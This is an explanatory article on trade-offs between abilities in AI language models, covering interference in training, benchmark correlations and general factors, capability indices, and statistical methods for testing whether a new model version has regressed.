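# Trade-offs between abilities in AI models: does training for one set of benchmarks lower scores on others?

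## What it means for one ability to cost another

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Its abilities come from training, which sets the values of these parameters. Fixing a bug, recalling a date and writing a short story all depend on the same parameters, so training that improves one of these abilities can also improve or worsen the others.

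The worry became public on January 26, 2026, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was asked at a developer town hall about GPT-5.2, whose prose users found "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with that of the older GPT-4.5. "I think we just screwed that up," Altman answered, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He explained that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another." Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026) described this as a deliberate trade of writing quality for technical gains. Wilkins, in *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, asked whether models will now have to be weaker in some fields to be strong in others. But a company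 can neglect writing even if its networks are large enough to write and code well at once, and distinguishing neglect from networks that are too small requires some terms.

### How training shapes several abilities at once

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The network learns to predict each next piece of text in a very large corpus, and whenever it gives the true next piece a low probability, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to raise it. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant, so developers then apply supervised fine-tuning, which trains it further on example answers that someone wrote or chose in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make the kinds of answers that earned a reward more likely. Code suits reinforcement learning well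 because a program either passes its tests or fails them, whereas the quality of prose is harder to check.

All of these stages adjust the same parameters, and a little calculus gives the condition under which a step that helps one task harms another. Let L_A be the model's error on task A, and g_A its gradient, the list of rates at which that error grows as each parameter increases. Define L_B and g_B in the same way for task B. A small training step of size η on task A moves the parameters by −η g_A. To a first approximation, the error on task B then changes by

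ΔL_B ≈ −η (g_A · g_B),

where the dot stands for the sum of the products of matching entries. If that sum is positive, the error on B falls although nobody trained on B, and researchers call this transfer. If it is negative, the error on B rises, which is interference. Near zero, B stays where it was. Should a developer keep training on A alone for long enough, small harms can add up until most of B is gone, an outcome known as catastrophic forgetting.

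Developers see none of this directly, only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The rule can matter as much as the tasks. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, has both an accuracy score and an index that penalises confident mistakes and gives credit for admitting ignorance. *OpenAI’s Latest Model GPT-5.5 Tops Leaderboards for Coding* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but came third on the index, with 20 points against 33 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

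Benchmarks that aim at the same kind of ability, such as coding or factual recall, form a benchmark family. A score declines when a new version of a model scores lower than the old one on the same test. One score in a family can decline while the family as a whole goes up. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) found this pattern in coding when it compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores rose from 37% to 56% on Terminal-Bench v4.0 and from 54% to 62% on SWE-Atlas-QnA, but fell from 72% to 68% on DeepSWE.

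### The Pareto frontier

Suppose three models take a coding benchmark and a writing benchmark. P scores 70 on coding and 60 on writing, Q scores 80 and 50, and R scores 60 and 55. Switching from R to P raises the coding score by ten points and the writing score by five. Switching from P to Q raises the coding score by ten points but lowers the writing score by ten. P and Q form the Pareto frontier, the set of models for which every available alternative that is better on one ability is worse on another.

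A trade-off in the strict sense is a gain in one ability that comes with a loss in another at the same model size and training budget. Three models can't establish that moving from P to Q requires such a loss, and we haven't specified the size or budget of P and Q. Perhaps Q's developer had less money, or never tried to make it good at writing. To show that the ten-point loss was unavoidable, one has to show that no model of that size and budget can reach (80, 60). Building one such model would refute the claim. Failing to build one would be weaker evidence, and its strength would depend on how hard people had tried.

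Real frontiers move for this reason. Arena (2026), a site where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, plots its creative-writing rating against cost per task. On 22 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,525 points at 24 cents a task, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 1,521 points at 3 cents. Both are on the frontier, although on the usual rating scale a four-point lead means winning only about 50.6% of votes. Claude Opus 5.5 is not on the frontier because it had fewer points than Argon (1,518) and cost more (8 cents). The older Claude Fable 5.1 had 1,492 points at 46 cents, but that was not a fixed price for good prose, since the next version scored higher at about half the cost. A frontier shows only the best results among models that have been built and measured, and this plot leaves out 313 of the 425 ranked models because Arena lacks enough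 cost data for them.

### Why a score falls

Suppose a developer releases model Q as the next version of model P, and the writing score drops from 60 to 50. The drop could have four broad explanations, which require different remedies.

The network may be too small. A capacity limit is a bound on how much a network of a given size can store or compute, however it is trained. If P had already reached this limit, new coding skill had to displace something else it had learned, and only a larger network could hold both. Researchers have measured such limits directly in controlled settings, which a later section covers.

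With interference, by contrast, some settings of the same parameters may well score (80, 60), but training on code moved the model away from them. The developer could recover the lost points by mixing writing examples into the coding stage, without adding parameters.

The developer may also have spent its limited data, computing time and staff elsewhere. Altman gave this explanation, but neglect alone explains only why a score fails to rise, not why it falls. For writing to get worse, something else must also happen. The new version may start from a freshly pretrained network, so the work on the old one's prose has to be redone. Or the coding training may have done damage that the company could have repaired but didn't get around to. Such losses count as a trade-off at a fixed budget, because time spent on code can't be spent on prose. But a bigger budget would fix them without a larger network,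 which is not true of a capacity limit.

Finally, a model may keep an ability but appear weaker at it because the length, format or style of its answers changed. *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI's guide describes the model as more concise by default and suggests that developers revisit prompts containing "be concise". A company that kept such a prompt could get overly short answers and conclude that the new model writes worse, and graders who prefer long answers would reach the same conclusion.

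GPT-6 Astra may be an example of such a trade-off. Artificial Analysis found that it gained six points on the firm's general index over GPT-5.6 Sol but lost about 45 rating points on GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional work across 44 occupations. On the usual rating scale, that means the older model would win about 56% of direct comparisons. Astra also scored lower for presentation on a separate test of long office projects. It took 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 45 for Sol, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model trained to include only the context that matters. These results are consistent with Astra doing less per task by default and getting lower grades as a result, but they are also consistent with a loss of skill. Artificial Analysis reported the number of turns but did not name it as the cause.

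### Which comparisons can find the cause

People argue about trade-offs from three sorts of evidence, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

The easiest evidence to find is a list comparing many different models. On such lists, strong models tend to be strong at most things. For example, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first in Arena's creative-writing ranking and also led Artificial Analysis's general index at its highest setting. (The next section covers correlations between benchmarks.) This pattern is compatible with a strict trade-off within every model. Suppose a developer with a budget of 100 can reach any pair of coding and writing scores that adds up to 100, a developer with a budget of 120 can reach any pair that adds up to 120, and so on. Three developers with budgets of 100, 120 and 140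 might release models with coding and writing scores of (52, 48), (59, 61) and (71, 69). Both scores rise with budget, which hides the fact that each developer could have gained a point in coding only by giving up a point in writing.

Two versions of one product seem to be a fairer comparison, and they are what users experience. Between versions, however, a company may change the network's size, the pretraining data, the fine-tuning examples, the rewards and the default style at once. Even the test settings can differ. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the new model scored 83.0% on the company's own GDPval test and GPT-5.2 scored 70.9%, with the two run at different levels of reasoning effort. Comparing versions can show that a loss happened, but it cannot by itself show why.

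For that, a researcher needs runs of one experiment that differ in a single choice. Take one pretrained network, make two copies, give both the same coding training, mix writing examples into the training of one copy only, and repeat the whole thing a few times to see how much the scores wobble by chance. Any difference beyond the wobble comes from the writing examples, because nothing else changed. The same method can be turned on each explanation for Q's lost points:

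| Explanation | The one thing to change | Result in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity limit | Size of the network | Writing recovers only as the network grows |
| Interference | Order or mixture of the same training data | Writing recovers, coding stays at 80 |
| Effort spent elsewhere | Amount of writing data and training time | Writing recovers, coding stays at 80, the bill goes up |
| Changed length or style | Instructions in the prompt, with no training at all | Writing score recovers immediately |

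"Only" is the most important word in the capacity row. A larger network may also suffer less interference, so recovery at the larger size does not prove that the small network had run out of capacity. Proving that also requires a serious attempt to reach (80, 60) in the small network.

### The writing of GPT-5.2 and its successors

Altman's answer was about effort. A claim about capacity would need an experiment in which OpenAI trained writing adequately in a network of GPT-5.2's size and lost coding ability as a result, and Altman described none. OpenAI's launch material fits his account. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI presented GPT-4.5, in February 2025, as more natural to talk to and useful for improving writing, whereas the GPT-5.2 announcement focused on spreadsheets, presentations, tool use and code. Altman added that even models with a focus on coding should "write well,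 too," which suggests he thought the trade-off was avoidable.

The statement is good evidence of what OpenAI prioritised, but it does not show whether the coding training also damaged the prose, and it is very weak evidence of how much a network can hold. It is convenient for a chief executive to believe that the company was busy with something else, because that implies the fault is easy to fix. OpenAI also does not publish the sizes of these models, so outsiders cannot rule out that GPT-5.2's prose is worse partly because it is a smaller network than GPT-4.5.

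Arena's creative-writing ranking of November 2026 gives the complaint some outside support. GPT-4.5 ranked 71st. At their high reasoning settings, GPT-5 ranked 163rd, GPT-5.1 83rd and GPT-5.2 145th. OpenAI's rank therefore fell with GPT-5, mostly recovered with GPT-5.1 and fell again with GPT-5.2. GPT-5 came out only in August 2025, and swings like that over a few months look more like the result of changing choices in late training than of a network running out of capacity, although ranks in a crowded list can exaggerate small differences in votes.

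Users at first thought that later models had regained the lost quality. *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade* includes many reports that GPT-5.4's writing and personality were much improved, and that people could now use it for writing and editing, where earlier models had been no help. GPT-5.4 also raised OpenAI's score on GDPval, which measures professional work, by twelve points. If the users were right, writing and professional work improved together. This is evidence against a forced trade-off, though a larger training budget could have improved both even if one existed. The reports are impressions, and nobody in that discussion compared GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.4 on the same writing test.

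Arena votes are less encouraging. No OpenAI model was among the site's top fifteen for creative writing in November, so OpenAI had not regained the lead. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) shows that GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had all joined its text rankings by September, so the three can at best have ranked between 16th and 70th, ahead of GPT-4.5. Comparisons over time on Arena also need some care, because a model's rating can change even when its parameters don't. In May 2026 the site began counting votes from a new source, in which longer and harder prompts and coding requests are more common, and warned that scores might shift slightly.

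Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's Altman as conceding, at the launch of GPT-6.2 in November 2026, that there was "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with," and promising to prioritise it in upcoming releases. That complaint is broader than bad prose, but the explanation has not changed much in ten months.

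## What scores across many models show

The GPT-5.2 complaint concerned a few models from one company. Public score tables seem a better place to look for trade-offs because they cover hundreds of models from many developers. In these tables, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others, and several researchers have measured how closely the scores correlate. Interpreting those correlations as evidence about trade-offs takes a little statistics.

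### From a table of scores to one number

Scores for many models can be compared in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The columns have different units, such as percentages on one test and a chess-style rating on another, so they first need to be standardised. This means subtracting the column's average from each score, then dividing by the column's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. On any benchmark, a score of +1 then means the model did one standard deviation better than the average model in the table.

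The correlation between two benchmarks is the product of a model's standardised scores on each, averaged over all models, and lies between −1 and +1. Models that score above average on both benchmarks, or below average on both, raise it, while models that score above average on one and below average on the other lower it. Rank correlation uses each model's place in the ranking instead of its score, so it is less sensitive to a benchmark where most models score near 100%.

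Twelve benchmarks have 66 pairwise correlations. Researchers put these in a correlation matrix R, whose diagonal entries are 1, and summarise it with principal component analysis. The first principal component is the weighted sum of standardised scores that varies most across models. The squares of its weights w must add up to 1, because otherwise doubling the weights would increase the variance. The variance of the sum is wᵀRw, and its largest possible value, λ₁, is the largest eigenvalue of R. Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so K benchmarks have a total variance of K, and the first component accounts for λ₁/K of it. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier components.

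Suppose every pair of benchmarks had the same positive correlation r. The weights would then be equal, and the share of the first component would be

λ₁/K = (1 + (K − 1) r) / K.

If 12 benchmarks have an average correlation of r = 0.79, the first component accounts for about 81% of the variance in scores. A large first component therefore mostly reflects a high average correlation. The general factor is the single score that best summarises a model's results on many benchmarks, and it is usually this first component. The idea comes from psychology, where Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

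### How closely the scores agree

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, calculated the rank correlation for every pair of benchmarks with at least five models in common. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or "other") and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so models rank almost as similarly across categories as within them. Epoch's page gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another, while the newsletter version, *benchmark scores are well correlated*, gives 15.

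Other researchers went on to extract a general factor. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They removed near copies, first with a clustering algorithm and then by comparing names, which left 591. Every larger sample they tried gave very similar results. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 had scores on all five core benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used Artificial Analysis's leaderboard as of 6 July 2026 and kept the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear several times. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded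 Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores for 156 models from the same leaderboard.

| Source | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variance in the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | About 66%, as Krakauer reports it |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |
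| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

People's scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, according to Ilić and Gignac, and the human general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance. Language models' scores are more uniform across tests. Zhu checked how many components were real using parallel analysis, which compares each eigenvalue with those from tables of random numbers of the same shape. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, far above the random threshold of 1.79. The second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so by this rule only the general factor stands out from noise.

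Zhu also left out, one at a time, the four of the twelve benchmarks that test paid professional work or long tasks with tools, and predicted each model's missing score from its average on the other eleven. The average explained 77% of the variance in the missing scores. Summarising the eleven benchmarks by three factors instead raised this to 81%, but the single average did better with prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data worse. So there seems to be only a little structure beyond the general factor.

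### How agreement can hide a trade-off

Extending the earlier example of three developers with different budgets shows how a positive correlation can hide a trade-off. Suppose three models from one year have coding and writing scores of (24, 16), (20, 20) and (16, 24), and three from a later year have (96, 64), (80, 80) and (64, 96). Within each year, each extra point in coding comes with one point less in writing, so the correlation is exactly −1. Across all six models, the correlation is about +0.82, and the first principal component holds 91% of the variance, more than in any of the real tables above.

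The reason lies in an identity that holds for any two scores x and y:

Cov(x, y) = ¼ [Var(x + y) − Var(x − y)].

Cov is the covariance, which is the correlation before standardising and has the same sign. The correlation is therefore positive whenever the total varies more across models than the difference between coding and writing does. Among the six models, the total has a variance of 3,600 and the difference has a variance of about 363. A trade-off limits how a developer can divide a given total between coding and writing. However strict that limit is, the correlation will still be positive if totals vary enough across models.

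Release dates are public, so researchers can at least remove the effect of time by fitting a trend line of score against date for each benchmark and correlating what is left over. In the six-model example, this brings the correlation back to −1. In real scores on the five core benchmarks, Krakauer found that it lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, but all ten pairs still correlated positively, at 0.71 on average. In Zhu's larger and newer table, the first factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range included no fall at all. If these models have trade-offs, removing the effect of time is not enough to reveal them.

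Model size may also explain why scores on different tasks are correlated. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed a leaderboard of open models and concluded that the dominant factor appears to be a stand-in for the number of parameters. Zhu reports that after Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation between tasks dropped from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still clearly positive. Zhu could not do the same for the newest models, because their developers mostly keep parameter counts secret. Figures for training compute, the amount of calculation that went into training, were available for only 58 of them. Adjusting those for both date and compute weakened the general factor less than adjusting for date alone had (9 points against 17), so differences in compute do not seem to explain the correlation.

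Even models of the same age and size come from developers with unequal data, money and skill, so some score higher overall. Such differences can hide trade-offs, a problem biologists have struggled with for decades. An insect that uses more nutrients for flight should have fewer left for eggs, yet individuals that fly well often lay plenty of eggs too. *Proximate Drivers of Migration and Dispersal in Wing-Monomorphic Insects* explains this with the "Y-model", in which two traits correlate positively despite a trade-off if individuals differ more in how many resources they acquire than in how they divide them. In figs, the expected trade-off between seeds and the wasps that breed inside them appeared only after researchers controlled for how many resources each fig had. *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality* cites a meta-analysis in which field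 studies often found little or no sign of trade-offs that evolutionary theory assumes, and offers the same explanation.

Controlling for resources would mean comparing language models that had the same budget and differed only in how their developers spent it. No public leaderboard contains such a comparison.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and "Claudiness"

Because scores agree so closely, Epoch condenses them into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method to compare models that never took the same tests, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

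score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b))),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the difficulty of the benchmark and α_b its slope, meaning how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three sets of numbers together from the scores alone, without using release dates, and sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 has 150. WeirdML, a machine-learning test, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an index of 150 should therefore score about 59% on the first and 72% on the second.

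Since every slope is positive, a higher index means a higher predicted score on every benchmark. The formula therefore cannot represent a model that gained in coding and lost in mathematics. Such a model would get a middling index, with actual scores above the prediction on some tests and below it on others. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low index despite being very capable in its own field. When Ho and colleagues compared predicted and actual scores, several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, a multimodal one. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues took this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different things.

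Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for the same pattern. It covered benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from those of similar models. The first component explained only about half of the variance, perhaps because the benchmarks were more varied than the text-only tests in other studies. They included watching videos, operating a computer and playing the factory-building game Factorio. The component's main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for a test of graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) to 0.19 for the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

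The second component was much smaller, and only borderline significant when compared with random data. It had positive weights on agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out long tasks with tools, and negative weights on vision tests and the hardest FrontierMath tier. Epoch called it "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest scores on it were all Claude models, while the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's.

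When every weight of the first component is positive, the second must have both positive and negative weights, so the minus signs are not evidence that being good at agentic work lowers other scores. This is because principal components have to be at right angles to each other, which means that the products of their weights, added up over all benchmarks, come to zero. The second component does show that models of similar overall strength have different profiles, and that a model's profile is related to its developer.

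Later results suggest that the profile can change. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimates a model's capability using only the tests in one domain. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does mathematics as well as a typical model with a general index of 160, but does most other things less well. A mathematics index below the general index means that the model is weaker at mathematics than it is on average, but not necessarily that it got worse at mathematics.

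Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most Claude generations, including the recent ones, scored higher in software than on their general index. They scored lower in mathematics, but for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 the gap was within one point. Because the mathematics gap nearly closed while the software lead remained, being good at code seems unlikely to permanently lower mathematics scores. Anthropic may have achieved this by using a larger budget, so there could still be a trade-off at a fixed budget.

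### Deep or contingent

Epoch's "Claudiness" article offers two possible explanations for why scores move together. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability, which improves everything. In the "contingent" explanation, there are many separate abilities that each need their own work, but scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers work on every ability for each release. Benchmark tables would look about the same under either explanation.

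In a purely deep world there would be no trade-offs, because work on code would improve every other ability too. In a purely contingent world, time and money spent on code would be unavailable for writing or chemistry, so there would be a trade-off at any fixed budget, even in a network with plenty of spare capacity. The six-model example could be realistic only in the contingent world.

There are past examples of both narrow and general ability. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and useless for anything else, while early language models trained on ordinary web text overtook specialised systems at one language task after another. Epoch's analyst counts the Claudiness component as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The analyst gives more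 weight to the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data for particular industries, which would make little sense if skill at one thing carried over to everything else. But this data could also improve the models' abilities more widely.

Epoch proposed finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, which no developer trained for, and checking whether scores on it still follow the general factor. They should if abilities are deeply linked, but should lag if the general factor exists only because developers train for many abilities at once. Outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Benchmarks on which top models do badly also attract more attention, which biases the choice.

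Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026) still treats the question as open but reports two relevant results. Models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that probably nobody trained them on. On MirrorCode, which asks models to rebuild large software packages from scratch, they do nearly as well in programming languages with little training material as in common ones. Both results point towards the deep world, at least for reasoning tasks with checkable answers. It is less clear how far this holds for work that is harder to check, such as good prose, which is where users complained about GPT-5.2. Experiments that change only the training data can test directly whether gains carry over to other tasks, and a later section covers them.

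### Whether the general factor is weakening

If developers were specialising more, the general factor should account for less of the variance over time. Krakauer argues that this is happening. On four older benchmarks (general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programming tasks), the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 80% among seven models from the following six months. The share was 64% for the period from September 2024, when reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer, arrived.

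The last figure comes from only four models. With four models and four standardised columns of scores, at most three components can have any variance, so the first would account for at least a third of the total even if the scores were random. Krakauer could not run a significance test on so few models and calls the result descriptive. In the larger samples, a second component never passed the significance test.

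The evidence for the earlier fall is a little stronger, because it also appears when Krakauer adds a fifth benchmark, on graduate-level science. With that benchmark included, the share fell from 92% to 77%, based on seven models in each period. Krakauer attributes this to developers taking different approaches, with new network designs, tool use and training aimed at code. But many of these benchmarks were also getting too easy. When most models score close to the maximum, the remaining differences are largely noise, which weakens correlations even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before.

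Krakauer also finds trade-offs after removing the general factor (the first component) from the five-benchmark table. Seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks then correlate negatively, and the average correlation is −0.24. Krakauer interprets the negative pairs as trade-offs between knowledge and code, and between school arithmetic and competition mathematics.

Most of that result follows from arithmetic. The five weights of the first component were almost equal, so removing it leaves each model with five leftover scores that add up to roughly zero. If a model's leftover in one subject is positive, its leftovers in the other four must be negative on balance. For five leftovers of similar size, this forces the average correlation to be −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25, whether or not improving one ability lowers another. The correlations that stayed positive may still be informative. Those between competition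 mathematics and graduate science (0.59) and between school arithmetic and programming (0.53) suggest that some models are relatively better at hard reasoning and others at routine execution. But these are again differences between models in their relative strengths. When Krakauer removed only the time trend, which does not force correlations to be negative, none of the ten was negative.

### An index with four skills

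One number cannot describe a model with a lopsided profile, so in September 2026 researchers outside Epoch extended the index to four skills. They gave each model m four abilities θ_m1 to θ_m4 and each benchmark b four positive weights a_b1 to a_b4, which state how much each skill counts on that test. The expected score is

score(m, b) = g_b + (1 − g_b) σ(a_b1 θ_m1 + a_b2 θ_m2 + a_b3 θ_m3 + a_b4 θ_m4 − d_b),

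where σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the original index, d_b is the difficulty and g_b is the score that random guessing would earn, such as 0.25 on an exam with four options per question. Strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. If two skills count equally on a test, a model with abilities of 2 and 0 gets the same expected score as one with 1 and 1. Unlike the original, this formula can describe a new version that improved in one skill and declined in another.

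The researchers named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most:

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles (ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT) |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | Chemistry and biology questions, graduate science exams, FrontierMath |
| Agentic Capabilities | Long tasks (GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro) |
| Legacy QA | Older question-answering tests (OpenBookQA, BoolQ) |

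The model predicted held-out scores much better with four skills than with one, and better than with three. This is evidence that scores have more than one dimension, and it goes further than parallel analysis did on Zhu's twelve benchmarks. Part of the gain may come from including human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts, whose strengths differ from those of any AI model.

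The estimates for individual models are less certain. Only 6% of the table's cells contain scores, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced two different sets of axes. Even in the final version, four of the ten runs put the human groups and 18 older or smaller models in different places on the agentic axis, and fitted the scores just as well.

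To get stable axes, the researchers had to build assumptions into the calculation. One was that human experts are at least as good as skilled non-experts in every skill. Another was that each release in a model family is probably better than the last, and by more if more time has passed. Strong data can outweigh the second assumption, so the index can in principle show a decline. But with about six scores per model, the data are often weak, and the assumed improvement may hide a real loss that shows up on one or two tests.

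The effect is worst for Legacy QA. Nobody had tested any model released after mid-2024 on the eight benchmarks that define this axis most purely, so newer models' positions on it come from the assumption. If recent training had reduced that older question-answering skill, the index would probably still show an improvement.

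## Testing whether a new version got worse at something

The assumptions behind an index can hide a loss, so anyone who suspects a decline has to run the old and new versions on the same test. Many false alarms come from running the two versions under slightly different conditions.

### Giving both versions the same test

Before the first run, the tester should choose the prompts, the rule for extracting an answer, the reasoning effort, the tools, and the limits on time and tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and not change them between versions. Changing any of these can shift a score by several points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.0% at low effort and 55.4% at its second-highest setting, according to *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* (2026). A system card is the document of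 test results that Anthropic publishes with each major model. Comparing versions at several effort levels is safer than comparing them at one.

Extraction rules can distort scores even more. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) told the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 to answer "[yes]" or "[no]". The share of correctly formatted answers fell from 99.5% to 0.5% because the June version kept capitalising the first letter.

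Limits and graders need the same care. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 notes that a slower server completes fewer steps on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, because the time limit is fixed. It also cites a finding that changing the AI judge can shift scores on one research benchmark by 10 to 25 points. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* says that the new model can split the same text into up to 1.35 times as many tokens as its predecessor, so a limit of a million tokens could hold about a quarter less text for the new version.

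Testers also have to decide how to score requests that a model's safeguards block. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, evaluators could either retry its blocked requests on the weaker Opus 4.8 or count them as failures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes some evaluators as measuring the "pure" model and others the "practical" one that customers get. Either approach is legitimate, but a pure score for one version can't be compared with a practical score for the next.

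The same prompt may not suit both versions. Anthropic warns that Opus 4.7 takes instructions literally where earlier models read them loosely, so old prompts can give unexpected results. Running the old prompt on both versions still shows whether an existing product will break. To check whether the new version has lost an ability, it is better to tune a prompt for each version with equal effort, using practice items that are not in the test.

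### Comparing item by item

Suppose the old version gets 400 of 500 items right (80%) and the new one 410 (82%). The ten extra correct answers are a net figure. Say the new version got 40 items right that the old one had missed, and missed 30 that the old one had got right. The other 430 items came out the same way, so they don't favour either version. If the versions were equally good, each of the 70 changed items would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

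χ² = (gained − lost)² / (gained + lost) = (40 − 30)² / (40 + 30) = 100/70 ≈ 1.4.

When two versions are equally good, this number exceeds 3.84 in only 5% of comparisons and reaches 1.4 in about 23%. So the test establishes neither a gain nor a loss. The results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.3 points to a gain of about 5.3. With 70 changed items, the split would have had to be at least 44 to 26 to exceed 3.84.

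The same two-point rise would have been convincing if the new version had gained 12 items and lost 2. The score would still have gone from 80% to 82%, but χ² would be 100/14, or about 7.1. With so few changed items, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly, which here gives about 1.3%. Testers should keep the result for every item because the two percentages alone cannot distinguish these cases.

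Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so some answers change even when the same version is run twice. Chen and colleagues ran two versions of GPT-3.5 twice each on an opinion survey, and the answers differed on 2.8% of questions for one version and 7.0% for the other. At 7%, 35 answers on a 500-item test would change between two runs of the same version. Running each version several times reduces this noise and gives each item a pass rate for each version instead of a single right or wrong. Let d be the new pass rate minus the old one for an item. The test divides the average of d over all n items by its standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of d. In the example, with one run each, the average is 0.02 and the standard error is 0.0167, so the ratio is 1.2 and its square is again 1.4.

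The n in this formula is the number of items, and extra runs do not increase it. Anthropic ran Opus 4.8 five times on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, so n is 89, not 445. In its notes on Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic gives a standard error of 3.5 to 5 points per model for a related science benchmark, and treats 29.0% and 30.0% as the same result.

A large sample does not make a comparison fair if the two versions were tested on different items. Fronset's *A Newer Model Version Can Be Less Reliable on the First Attempt* reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave a usable first answer in 97.8% of 5,793 attempts, against 98.5% of 22,204 for the older Sonnet 4.6. The gap is almost four standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. But Fronset, which sells a service that picks models for its customers, does not link these rates to any particular kind of work, so the newer model may have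 received harder requests.

Failing to find a decline is also weak evidence that none occurred. If the new version in the 500-item example were really three points worse, the test would miss the loss more than half the time.

### Testing many benchmarks at once

Companies release models with scores on a dozen or more benchmarks. Suppose a new version's true performance is unchanged on 20 benchmarks, and someone tests each for a change at the 5% level. If the tests err independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. About half of these false alarms would look like gains, but the chance of at least one false decline is still 40%.

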